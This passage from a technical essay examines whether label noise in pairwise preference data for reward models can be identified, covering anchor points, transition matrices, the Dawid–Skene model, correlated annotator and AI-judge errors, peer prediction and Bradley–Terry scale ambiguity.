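| 95–5 | 5% | 70 to 72.2% |
| 99–1 | 1% | 70 to 70.4% |

None of these bounds requires an anchor point. If we also assume that everyone truly agrees on the most lopsided comparison, the noise rate equals the bound, and the 95–5 split gives exactly 72.2%.

The direction of the preference is never in doubt. Subtracting one half from both sides of the equation and rearranging gives

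*p* − ½ = (*q* − ½)/(1 − 2*e*).

The denominator is positive and at most 1, so the true majority is on the same side as the recorded one and at least as large. In *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) point out that symmetric noise also does not change which label is most likely when there are more than two classes.

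The size of the preference can still be uncertain, especially for the comparisons used to derive the bound. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 70% vote corresponds to a reward difference between 0.85 and 0.96. For the 95–5 comparison, the difference is at least 2.94 but has no upper limit, because the true preference may be unanimous.

If the two labels can flip at different rates, each rate has its own bound. Suppose the recorded share for the first answer ranges from 5 to 95% across comparisons. Then neither *a* nor *b* can exceed 0.05, and a recorded share of 70% corresponds to a true share between 68.4 and 73.7%. The majority's true preference is uncertain only if the recorded share is between 47.5 and 52.5%.

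These calculations assume we know the recorded shares exactly. With few votes per comparison, the most lopsided split can arise by chance. If 20 people vote on each of 1,000 comparisons and each vote has a 90% chance of being for A, about 120 comparisons will be unanimous, which would wrongly suggest that *e* is zero.

Many datasets have only one label per comparison, so the developer has to estimate the shares with a model. Zhang and colleagues warn that neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially when trained on noisy labels. If a network predicts 99–1 when the correct split is 95–5, the developer will set the limit on *e* too low.

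Estimating the share at a single point also takes a lot of data. By a formula that de Juan and colleagues cite, halving the error can require about 4,000 times as much data when there are ten features and the share changes at a limited rate as they vary. They avoid this by looking for the group of cases, above a minimum size, whose recorded labels are most nearly unanimous, and counting the labels in the whole group. A group of 10,000 comparisons with a 5% minority share has a margin of error of less than half a percentage point.

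If the group contains cases that are not anchor points, the estimated noise rate has what de Juan and colleagues call an "unavoidable positive bias". The group's minority share is still an upper bound on *e*, because it is an average of shares that are all at least *e*.

### Three or more labels without anchor points

A third label, such as "equally good", makes it possible to identify the matrix without anchor points. We can plot the true shares for each comparison as a point in a triangle, where the corners represent unanimous comparisons and the centre an even three-way split. The transition matrix maps this triangle onto a smaller one, whose corners are the columns of the matrix. The recorded shares all lie inside the smaller triangle, so to find the matrix we need to work out that triangle from them.

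If there are anchor points, they mark the corners. Without them, many triangles could enclose the same points. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, choose the smallest triangle, a method called volume minimisation. They prove that this gives the right matrix if each true label is more likely to be recorded correctly than as any other label and the true shares are "sufficiently scattered".

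For three labels, the true points are sufficiently scattered if a rubber band stretched around them would enclose the largest circle that fits in the original triangle, and no copy of the triangle rotated around that circle would enclose all the points.

For example, suppose that on one comparison 80% truly prefer A, 20% consider the answers equal, and nobody prefers B, and that five more comparisons cover the other arrangements of 80, 20 and 0%. No comparison is unanimous, but the six are scattered enough to identify the matrix. The six arrangements of 60, 40 and 0% would not be scattered enough, because the rubber band around them would cut through the circle near each corner.

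The condition still requires some certainty, because for each label there must be comparisons on which it is never anyone's true label. This follows from the circle touching the middle of each side of the triangle, where one label has a true share of zero.

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, after flipping 45% of the labels in each class to another class. Their classifier was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the best alternative. When they removed the images most likely to be anchor points, the figures were 56.1% and 38.4%. But on a million clothing images with real labelling errors, their classifier beat the best alternative by less than one percentage point. This suggests that the method works well for the errors it assumes, but that real errors may be of a different kind.

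### Why two labels still need anchor points

With only two labels, the triangle becomes a line segment from "nobody prefers A" to "everyone prefers A", and the largest circle inside the triangle becomes the whole segment. The true shares can cover the segment only if there are comparisons at both ends, and those comparisons are anchor points.

The algebra gives the same result. For *C* classes, the sufficiently scattered condition concerns all vectors *v* whose entries add up to at least √(*C* − 1) times the vector's length. It must be possible to build each of them by adding non-negative multiples of the true label probabilities. When *C* = 2, the requirement is

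*v*₁ + *v*₂ ≥ √(*v*₁² + *v*₂²).

Squaring both sides leaves *v*₁*v*₂ ≥ 0, so the condition covers every vector with no negative entries, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). We cannot build (1, 0) from mixed preferences, because each would add something to the second entry. So at least one comparison must have true shares of exactly (1, 0), and another (0, 1). These comparisons are anchor points, which is why Li and colleagues limit their claim that anchor points are unnecessary to more than two classes.

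Volume minimisation therefore adds nothing for pairwise feedback. The recorded shares range from 5 to 95%, and the shortest segment that contains them has the same endpoints, so the method would choose *e* = 0.05 and convert the 70% vote to 72.2%, the same answer as before. That answer is right only if the extremes are anchor points.

A developer with two labels could instead assume a shape for the true preferences. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) assumes that the log-odds of the true label are a weighted sum of known features. It shows that this assumption identifies the matrix without anchor points if none of the features is redundant. For instance, the true share for A might follow a logistic curve as A gets longer relative to B. Label noise compresses the curve, so it levels off at *b* and 1 − *a* instead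 of 0 and 1. The developer can estimate these limits from the shape of the curve, even if no comparison reaches them.

But people with fixed tastes can produce the same curve. Suppose 5% of people always prefer the first answer, 5% always prefer the second, and the rest respond to length along a logistic curve. Error-free labels from this population would look exactly like labels with a 5% noise rate from a population in which everyone responds to length along that curve. The assumed curve identifies the noise rate only because it rules out people with fixed tastes.

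### When the noise rate depends on the comparison

*CleanRM* gives two examples that make a single noise rate seem implausible for preference data. In the first, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and one answer changes the time to 2 PM. Few annotators would choose that answer. In the second, one answer offers practical help and the other offers empathy, and both are reasonable. *CleanRM* suggests that some annotators may choose empathy even when the true preference is for practical help, and it counts those choices as noise, though they could just as well reflect real differences in values.

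Once the noise rate can vary, each comparison has its own equation:

*q*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) + (1 − *a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*))*p*(*x*).

Here *x* stands for the comparison. Each recorded share now has three unknowns. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) describes the general problem as a change in the matrix entries from constants to functions of *x*.

If the two flip rates are equal and below one half on each comparison, a 70% vote again allows a true share anywhere from 70 to 100%, because the 95–5 comparison limits only its own noise rate. The option that wins the vote still has the larger true share, but this depends on the flip rates being equal. If they can differ, the true share can again be anything from 0 to 100%, even if *a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) must be below 1.

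It is unclear how much this matters in practice. De Juan and colleagues say that assuming a constant matrix has worked well even when the noise may vary. But *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods that estimate a transition matrix performed substantially worse when the noise depended on the image than when it was symmetric. Performance also measures only how often a classifier chooses the right label, which it can do even if its estimate of the share of people who prefer that label is wrong.

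Several approaches try to restore identification by linking the noise rates of different comparisons. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar cases have similar transition matrices. This assumption seems reasonable but cannot be enough alone, because a constant matrix satisfies it and, as we saw, a constant noise rate could be anything from 0 to 5% when the most lopsided split is 95–5. Similarity can spread information about noise from one comparison to its neighbours, but only if there is a source of that information, such as anchor points in each neighbourhood.

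*MIND* (Ren, 2026) studies labels produced by AI models and treats each case's matrix as a blend of a few basic matrices, one for each type of error. To identify them, Ren assumes that each type of error has some cases that belong to it alone. The proof sketch then treats each basic matrix as recoverable because correct labels are more likely than incorrect ones. But that condition did not identify even a single constant noise rate in the 95–5 example. Each group of cases still seems to need anchor points for the true labels, or some substitute.

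Another approach is to specify what causes the errors. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides each case into a part that determines the true label and a part that contributes to the noise, and proves that the noise transition matrix is identifiable if we can recover the second part. It also treats the labels of examples judged reliable as clean. For preferences, this division is contentious. Length might cause errors because long answers are tiring to read, but people may also prefer a longer or shorter answer.

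Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, apply this idea to language models. They assume that true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the flip rate is a logistic function of the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and the estimated difference in reward. They prove that the right flip rates lead to the right preferences, and that their procedure converges to the right flip rates if the model predicts the true preferences. Each proof assumes the other's conclusion, so together they don't show that noisy labels determine both the preferences and the flip rates.

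The experiments are more encouraging. With 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, a small model trained with this method identified the preferred answer 70.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the best alternative. But Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using the same kind of logistic model as the method, flipping every label whose simulated flip probability was above a threshold. The method was therefore well suited to learn the pattern of errors, although they made this harder by giving it only the length-based features.

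*Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) instead changes the target from each case's true label to the label most likely to be true, which is easier to infer from noisy data. This makes sense for recognising objects in photographs, but for preferences it would reduce a true 70–30 split between A and B to the single label A and discard the minority.

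The remaining options require more information. A developer could collect confidence scores, but would have to know how accurate they are. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) shows that two-class problems become identifiable with at least three labels per case, if the labels fit its model. *CleanRM* and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) both use a small clean dataset. The second paper's main application is diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays. A panel of radiologists can check some of the X-rays, but it is less obvious who could certify a preference between honesty and kindness.

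### Could human values have anchor points?

The best candidates for anchor points are comparisons in which one answer fails at something everybody wants, such as by giving the wrong appointment time, being nonsense, or insulting a grieving user. A developer could also turn an anchor point for "first better" into one for "second better" by swapping the answers.

These comparisons don't have to be perfectly one-sided. Suppose that 98% of people truly prefer the better answer in the most lopsided comparison, and that the recorded split is 95–5. The noise rate is then about 3.1%, instead of the 5% we would get by assuming that everyone prefers the better answer, and the true share behind the 70% vote is 71.3% instead of 72.2%. For most purposes this difference would be negligible.

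It matters much more whether easy comparisons have the same noise rate as hard ones. Chew and colleagues distinguish momentary lapses, such as pressing the wrong key, from errors caused by difficulty. Lapses may be about as common on every comparison, and easy comparisons can put an upper bound on their rate. But easy comparisons provide little evidence about errors caused by difficulty.

Suppose annotators slip 5% of the time on every comparison, and on hard comparisons they also misjudge which answer they would prefer 15% of the time, independently of the slips. A label flips if exactly one of these errors occurs, so the noise rate on hard comparisons is 18.5%. A 70% vote on a hard comparison corresponds to a true share of 82%, well above the range of 70 to 72.2% that we calculated from the easy ones.

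The natural assumption that people err at least as often on hard comparisons as on easy ones doesn't help here. We need an upper limit on the noise rate for hard comparisons, and the rate for easy ones would give only a lower limit. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes a similar assumption when it simulates errors in judging which of two preferences is stronger. It makes errors more common when the two are close in strength, which it describes as more realistic than uniform noise.

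The most lopsided comparisons may also reflect a shared bias. If 98% of annotators choose an answer with a confident claim that almost nobody notices is false, the method will treat the comparison as a near-perfect anchor point for that answer. The developer would conclude that the noise rate is at most 2%, although nearly all of those annotators would choose the other answer if they checked the claim.

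Conflicts of values raise a further problem, because anchor points rely on comparisons on which everyone agrees, and people disagree about how to trade one value against another. We might find anchor points for "do not insult the bereaved", but not for how much candour to give up for the sake of comfort. A developer who uses the first kind of comparison to correct votes on the second has to assume that the channel distorts both equally.

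## Using several labels on the same comparison

Besides checking comparisons against one another, a developer can look for errors by asking several people about the same comparison and seeing how often they agree. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene worked out how to estimate error rates from such agreement. In their example, several anaesthetists had judged the same patients' fitness for surgery, and nobody knew the right answers.

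The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each case has one true label and that annotators' errors are independent given that label. For example, if the true label is A, learning that one annotator chose B does not change the probability that another will.

If a comparison has one true label, the true share who prefer A must be 0 or 100%, whereas in earlier sections it could be any percentage. A 70% vote for A then means either that A is right and 30% of the annotators made a mistake, or that B is right and 70% did. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use this model and acknowledge that it treats disagreement as measurement error, not as several valid answers.

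Chew and colleagues distinguish tasks with one shared truth from tasks in which each annotator has their own. The question of who is South Africa's president has one correct answer, but the better choice between practical help and empathy may depend on the annotator. If a developer applies the model to the second task, it will still produce an error rate for every annotator, but those rates will count differences in taste as errors.

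When there is one true label, the developer needs to know how accurate each annotator is to use the votes well. Suppose seven of ten annotators choose A, and that A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand. If every annotator is right 70% of the time, the odds in favour of A are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. But if the seven are right only 60% of the time and the three who chose B are right 95% of the time, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favour of B.

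### Why two annotators are not enough

The unknowns are the share of comparisons whose true label is "first better" and two error rates for each annotator, one for each true label. With *K* annotators, that makes 2*K* + 1 unknowns. The data are the frequencies of the 2ᴷ possible patterns of answers. These frequencies add up to 1, so they provide 2ᴷ − 1 equations.

| Annotators | Equations | Unknowns |
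|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Hanada and Futami give an example in which labels from two annotators are not enough to determine how accurate each annotator is. Each annotator chooses the first answer half the time, and they agree on 62% of comparisons. They could be right 80% and 70% of the time, because they would then agree with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. They could also be right 98% and 62.5% of the time. Both pairs of accuracies would produce every pattern of answers with the same frequency, so collecting more comparisons would not show which pair is correct.

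A third annotator can settle the matter. Suppose for simplicity that each true label is equally common and that each annotator errs equally often on both. Let *s* be twice an annotator's accuracy minus one, so that *s* is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For any two annotators *i* and *j*,

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = *sᵢsⱼ*.

Suppose a new annotator agrees with the original two on 74% and 66% of comparisons. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve the new annotator and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, the square of the new annotator's *s*. So *s* is 0.8, and the new annotator is right 90% of the time. The original two must then be right 80% and 70% of the time, which rules out the other explanation.

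The true labels may not be equally common, and an annotator may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Three annotators are still enough, because the developer can use how all three sets of answers vary together, as well as how each pair does. Hanada and Futami give formulas that recover all seven unknowns, but the formulas can't determine which label is which.

### Kruskal's theorem

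Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. The usual proof that three labels are enough relies on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977.

We can arrange the frequencies of the answer patterns in a block of numbers with one dimension for each annotator. If errors are independent, each true label contributes a simple block, formed by multiplying one list of probabilities per annotator. The observed block is a weighted sum of these simple blocks. Kruskal proved that a three-dimensional block can be split into such a sum in only one way if the lists differ enough from one another. With only two annotators, the block is a flat table, which can usually be split in many ways.

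Whether the lists differ enough depends on a number *k* for each annotator, which is the largest number such that every set of *k* of their lists is linearly independent (meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others). The three values of *k* must add up to at least 2*r* + 2, where *r* is the number of true labels, so with two true labels they must add up to at least 6. An annotator whose answers depend on the true label has *k* = 2, so three such annotators just meet the requirement. If one of the three instead clicks at random, that annotator has the same list for both true labels and *k* = 1, which lowers the total to 5.

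Yang Liu, Hao Cheng and Kun Zhang applied the theorem to noise that varies from case to case. Their result, as restated by Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) in *Instant*, is that three informative noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the transition matrix for a given case. A label is informative if its transition matrix has full rank. When there are two possible answers, this means that the recorded answer depends on the true one. The labels must also be independent of each other given the true label.

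With this approach, the developer can avoid assuming a single noise rate for all comparisons, but three labels on one comparison are not enough. They give only one pattern of answers, and the theorem requires the frequencies of all the patterns. The developer therefore has to find many comparisons that are alike in whatever affects the noise, and get three labels for each.

The result requires independence. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, study several labels for different things in one photograph, such as "sea", "blue" and "dolphin". They prove that the labels for "blue" and "dolphin" help identify the noise in the label for "sea" if they are independent once we know whether the sea is really there. If they are dependent, the three labels are not enough to identify that noise. The same mathematics applies when the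 labels come from three annotators.

Two annotators can be enough if the developer has other information. Hanada and Futami use a method from medical testing that divides the cases into two groups. For preferences, one group could be comparisons in which only the first answer cites a source, and the other could be comparisons in which only the second does. If the true labels are more often "first better" in one group, but each annotator's error rates are the same in both, there are six equations and six unknowns, and the solution is unique. The estimates become unstable if the two groups have nearly the same mix of true labels. The method also fails if citations affect the annotators' error rates.

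### Which label is which

Even with three good annotators, the equations have two solutions. In the example, the annotators were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If we swapped every true label, they would be right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and they would still agree with one another exactly as often. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (Yu, Ding and Bach, 2022) proves a similar result for programs that label data by simple rules. The developer can learn how accurate each rule is without any correct labels, but only "up to label swapping".

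The usual remedy is to assume that annotators do better than chance. Knowing this about one annotator is enough, because the answers then show whether each of the others tends to agree with that person. For a whole dataset, the assumption seems safe unless the buttons are badly labelled.

Assuming that annotators beat chance is less safe when error rates vary. If the developer estimates the rates separately for different kinds of comparison, each kind again has two solutions, and someone has to choose between them. Suppose annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time in most comparisons, but only 30% of the time when the worse answer contains a plausible falsehood. If the developer assumes that they beat chance on every kind of comparison, the method will correctly find that their accuracy on the comparisons with falsehoods is either 30% or 70%, but will then choose 70% and treat the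 answers containing falsehoods as the preferred ones.

### Agreement about the wrong thing

Now suppose that three annotators ignore quality and each independently choose the longer answer 90% of the time. The longer answer comes first in half the comparisons. All three annotators choose the first answer in 36.5% of comparisons and the second in another 36.5%. Each of the six patterns in which they disagree occurs in 4.5% of comparisons.

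These are exactly the frequencies we would get from three annotators who each identify the better answer 90% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model fits perfectly and gives each annotator an accuracy of 90%, but the "true label" it recovers is the longer answer. If the better answer is the longer one in 60% of comparisons, the annotators are right only 58% of the time.

More annotators with the same habit would make the recovered label match length more closely, and they would not expose the mistake. With four or more annotators there are more equations than unknowns, so the developer can test the model. Here the data would pass the test because the annotators' answers are independent given a hidden label, even though it isn't the label the developer wanted.

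The test is more useful if annotators respond to both quality and length. Suppose quality and length are unrelated, and each annotator chooses the better answer 90% of the time when it is also longer and 50% of the time when it is shorter, or 70% overall. With three annotators, the model again fits perfectly, but it estimates their accuracy at 78% because it treats agreement caused by length as evidence of accuracy.

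With a fourth annotator, the model predicts that all four will agree on 37.8% of comparisons, but they agree on 39.1%. Given enough data, the developer could tell from this small discrepancy that the annotators have more in common than a single hidden label. The developer could not tell from the votes which common cause is the preference and which is the bias, because quality and length affect the votes in exactly the same way.

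Agreement between annotators can identify what their labels have in common, which is the target preference only if the annotators share no bias. Suppose 70% of annotators usually choose the better answer, but in one of every ten comparisons with a 70–30 split, the majority chooses the worse answer because they all missed the same flaw. If 70% vote for A, there is then a 90% chance that A is better, however many people vote. If we treated the errors as independent, a thousand votes would make us practically certain that A is better.

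### What dependent errors do to calibration

Hanada and Futami use repeated labels to check whether a model's stated probabilities are right. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it rates 80% likely to be better are better 80% of the time. Noisy labels can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, and adjusting the model to match them can make its calibration worse.

The method applies the earlier correction for known flip rates to individual labels, recorded as 1 or 0, instead of to vote shares. A corrected label can be below 0 or above 1, but its average for each true label equals that label. Averages don't require independence, so the correction works even when annotators make the same mistakes, provided the developer knows the flip rates from another source, such as trusted labels. If the developer has to estimate the rates from the annotators' answers, the annotators'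 errors must be independent given the true label and the model's prediction. In both cases, the rates must not vary with the model's prediction among comparisons with the same true label.

Hanada and Futami also tested the method on photographs that three people had labelled as animals or vehicles. They did not know whether the labellers' errors were independent. Before any adjustment, the model's probabilities differed from the reference labels by an average of 2.1 percentage points. Adjusting the model to match the average vote increased this gap to 4.4 points, while using the corrected labels reduced it to 0.5. When the gap was measured against the average vote instead, the ranking was reversed, and the model adjusted to match that vote looked best.

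This is good evidence that the correction can work despite some departures from its assumptions. But people who mistake a photograph of a truck for an animal have probably clicked carelessly, and careless clicks are close to independent. A shared taste for long or confident answers would instead lead labelers to make the same errors on the same comparisons.

### How independent are real annotators?

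To measure whether errors are correlated, researchers need a standard of correctness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used three datasets of language puzzles, each with 100 human labels per item, and treated the majority label as correct. In two of the datasets, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Kohli compared nine AI models from seven developers. On one dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

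*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. The nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes, and by this formula no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

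Some of this correlation could arise because hard items cause more errors for everyone, which would also violate the Dawid–Skene model. Kohli grouped items by how much the human annotators disagreed and found that difficulty measured this way explained only a small part of the shortfall in accuracy on this dataset. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on this dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another.

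Pairwise judgements give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges based on five small open models were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference. Adding small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 judges, but the combined panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone.

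People seem to be more independent than models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But this estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it cannot detect groups of people who make the same mistakes. It also counts the majority answer as correct, so if most people share a bias, it counts anyone who avoids the bias as wrong. This problem is hard to avoid for preferences, because the obvious standard for what people want is what they say they want.

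An experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows that low correlation can be misleading. They left the judges' votes unchanged but reversed up to a fifth of the reference labels, choosing pairs on which judges who favoured a particular screen position had strongly supported the losing answer. The majority was then wrong on nearly all the reversed pairs. Yet the measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though it had become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues recommend using about 100 trusted labels to look for shared errors.

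### Rewarding honest answers

Another approach changes annotators' incentives. Peer-prediction methods pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's answers, so that they earn more by answering honestly even when nobody can check the truth. Paying only for agreement would not work, because everyone could choose the first answer every time and still be paid.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a solution in 2013. In simplified form, it pays two annotators based on how often they agree on the same comparison, minus how often their answers match on different comparisons. If both always choose the first answer, their answers match in both cases, so they earn nothing. If both judge quality honestly and are right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of shared comparisons and match on 50% of unrelated ones, so the score is 0.18.

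This removes the incentive to give the same answer every time, but not shared bias. Two annotators who choose the longer answer 90% of the time agree on 82% of shared comparisons and score 0.32. They earn more than the honest pair, and checking length takes less effort than reading the answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee that honest reporting earns the most does not cover this case, because annotators in their model have only one kind of information about each item.

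Xi Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed in 2016 that this problem is unavoidable when annotators can coordinate on some feature of the items that takes little effort to observe. They also found that checking annotators against a few trusted evaluations, when these are available, can give better incentives than a large class of peer-prediction methods.

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. It rewards both accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so those who prefer B expect B to be more popular than those who prefer A do. People who prefer B should therefore expect the group to underestimate B's popularity, which makes B their best answer.

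Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy under his method if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and people start from the same beliefs and update them rationally. But the method rewards people for reporting their opinion even if it is biased, so someone who sincerely prefers an answer because of a false claim does best by reporting that preference.

The predictions can sometimes reveal a mistake most people make. Suppose 70% of annotators choose A without noticing that it contains a false claim, and predict that 90% will choose it. The other 30% notice the claim but expect most people to miss it, and predict that 80% will choose A. The average prediction for A is 87%, so A is less popular than predicted and B is more popular. Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed in 2017 choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which here is B.

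This can overcome a shared bias if some annotators recognise it and know that others don't. If nobody notices the false claim, nobody will predict that it fools people, so the method can't detect the error. Surprising popularity is also weaker evidence about preferences than about facts. For example, 30% of people might like short answers while everyone underestimates how common this taste is. B, the shorter answer, would then be surprisingly popular even though the 70% who chose A had made no mistake.

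## What an assumed choice model adds

A formula for how people choose offers another way to find errors, because it links the votes on different comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of choosing A over C should equal the log-odds of choosing A over B plus those of choosing B over C.

Random flips break this rule. Suppose the reward falls by 1 from A to B and by another 1 from B to C, and the channel flips 10% of labels:

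| Comparison | Reward gap | Share without flips | Recorded share | Log-odds of recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.776 |
| B over C | 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.776 |
| A over C | 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.416 |

The first two log-odds add up to 1.552, but the third is 1.416. Flips reduce all three, but they reduce the largest by a greater proportion because no recorded share can exceed 90%.

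The developer can work backwards from this mismatch to the flip rate. Let *d* be the first answer's share minus the second's, so a 70–30 vote has *d* = 0.4. If the corrected log-odds have to add up, some algebra gives

(1 − 2*e*)² = *d*(AB) × *d*(BC) × *d*(AC) / (*d*(AB) + *d*(BC) − *d*(AC)).

Here the right-hand side is 0.64, so 1 − 2*e* is 0.8 and *e* is 10%. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make *e* 90%, so we still have to assume that most labels are right. None of the three comparisons is an anchor point, and one vote per annotator is enough. But the method fails if people are evenly split on any of the pairs, because flipping labels at random does not change a 50–50 vote.

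The 70% vote for A over B therefore becomes more informative if the developer adds a third answer. Suppose 70% also choose B over C. The flip rate then depends on the vote between A and C:

| Recorded share for A over C | Flip rate | True share behind the 70% vote |
|---|---|---|
| 84.5% | 0 | 70% |
| 83.4% | 5% | 72.2% |
| 82.0% | 10% | 75% |
| 77.7% | 20% | 83.3% |
| 70.0% | 30% | 100% |

A share above 84.5% or below 70% would contradict the model. Within that range, a small difference in one vote share can matter a lot. In the earlier example, the developer would need about 3,300 votes on each pair for the mismatch in the log-odds to reach two standard errors. Reward models can pool evidence from many different comparisons, but they then also depend on assumptions about how rewards vary with the answers' features.

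### Slips or ordinary choices

The calculation assumes that people's true choices follow the logistic curve exactly and that any departure from it is an error. But we could also describe the recorded shares with a single curve,

P(A over B) = 0.1 + 0.8 × logistic(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

and no flips at all. This is a perfectly good choice curve. It rises with the reward gap, gives 50% when the rewards are equal, and makes the chances of choosing A and B add up to 1. It would describe people who choose the answer they like less at least one time in ten, however large the gap, perhaps because they want variety or because their mood affects their judgement. It would also describe a group in which a fifth of people click at random, or some other mixtures of annotators who differ in ways the developer cannot see.

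The two descriptions predict the same votes on every pair, so more answers or more annotators would not help to choose between them. They also give the same rewards, with a 70% vote corresponding to a reward gap of 1.10 in both. They differ in how many votes they count as mistakes, and therefore in whether 75% or 70% of people's intended choices are for A. A developer who wants only a reward function could ignore this difference, but it matters for estimating how many people prefer A.

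Assuming a different curve would change the rewards too. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic. The two curves have nearly the same shape, but the estimated flip rate depends on the small differences between them. Suppose choices follow Thurstone's curve, the channel flips 5% of labels, and the resulting labels favor A over B and B over C by 70 to 30. A would then be preferred to C in 84.3% of the labels comparing them. A developer who assumed the logistic curve would infer a flip rate of about 1%.

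With three answers, the developer has three vote shares and three unknowns (two reward gaps and the flip rate), so no share is left over to test the curve. With four answers, there are six shares and four unknowns. The developer could then find that a logistic curve with a constant flip rate doesn't fit, but even a perfect fit wouldn't show whether people made mistakes or chose as they intended.

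### The scale of the reward

Flips are not the only way to model noisy labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, set them beside a second kind of noise, in which people are uncertain and choose A over B with probability

logistic((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/*ω*).

A larger *ω* means more uncertainty and brings every share closer to 50%. Unlike with flips, the shares still approach 100% as the reward gap grows.

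No set of comparisons can reveal *ω*, because the formula contains only the ratio of the reward gap to *ω*. A 70% vote for one answer means this ratio is 0.85. The gap could be 0.85 with *ω* = 1, or 8.5 with *ω* = 10. People could care slightly about the difference between the answers and choose carefully, or care a lot and choose erratically.

An arbitrary reward scale is often harmless, since it doesn't change the ranking of the answers. In RLHF, developers also choose how strongly to penalise the trained system for departing from its original behaviour. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving that penalty, so a suitable penalty can make up for an arbitrary scale.

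The problem is more serious if *ω* varies. Suppose people care equally about accuracy in chemistry answers and tone in letters of condolence, but are twice as uncertain when they judge the chemistry. The fitted reward gaps for accuracy will be half as large as those for tone. A reward model could then learn that accuracy matters half as much as tone, and apply that weighting to answers where improving one means sacrificing some of the other.

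A larger reward scale with more flips can also fit the same votes as a smaller scale with fewer flips. If all the reward gaps are very large, the logistic curve turns into a step, so people always choose the better answer and every minority vote is a flip. With a smaller scale, most minority votes are close calls. The 70% vote alone fits either very large gaps with 30% flips or a smaller scale with no flips.

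None of this may matter if the developer only needs to know which answer is better. Im and Li prove that preference training can rank new pairs almost perfectly despite randomly flipped preference labels, if the flip rate is far enough below one half and the data form two tight, well-separated clusters. The flip rate can be closer to one half when the dataset is larger.

### What the data contain without a formula

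Without an assumed choice model, comparison data give only the probability that each answer in a pair is recorded as the winner, including any effects of contamination. Pukdee and colleagues work out when a Bradley–Terry model can represent these probabilities.

The Bradley–Terry formula fits these probabilities exactly if we can give each answer a positive number *h* such that, for every pair,

(records of A beating B) / (records of B beating A) = *h*(A)/*h*(B).

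One way to guarantee this is to draw each prompt's winning answer from one pool and its losing answer, independently, from another. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of how many times more common it is in the first pool than in the second. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may not fit if someone writes the better answer by editing the worse one, because the two answers are then closely related.

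When the formula doesn't fit, standard training still produces a reward function. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the rewards whose predicted shares are closest to the recorded ones, on average over the comparisons in the data. (Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The rewards therefore depend on which pairs the developer collected.

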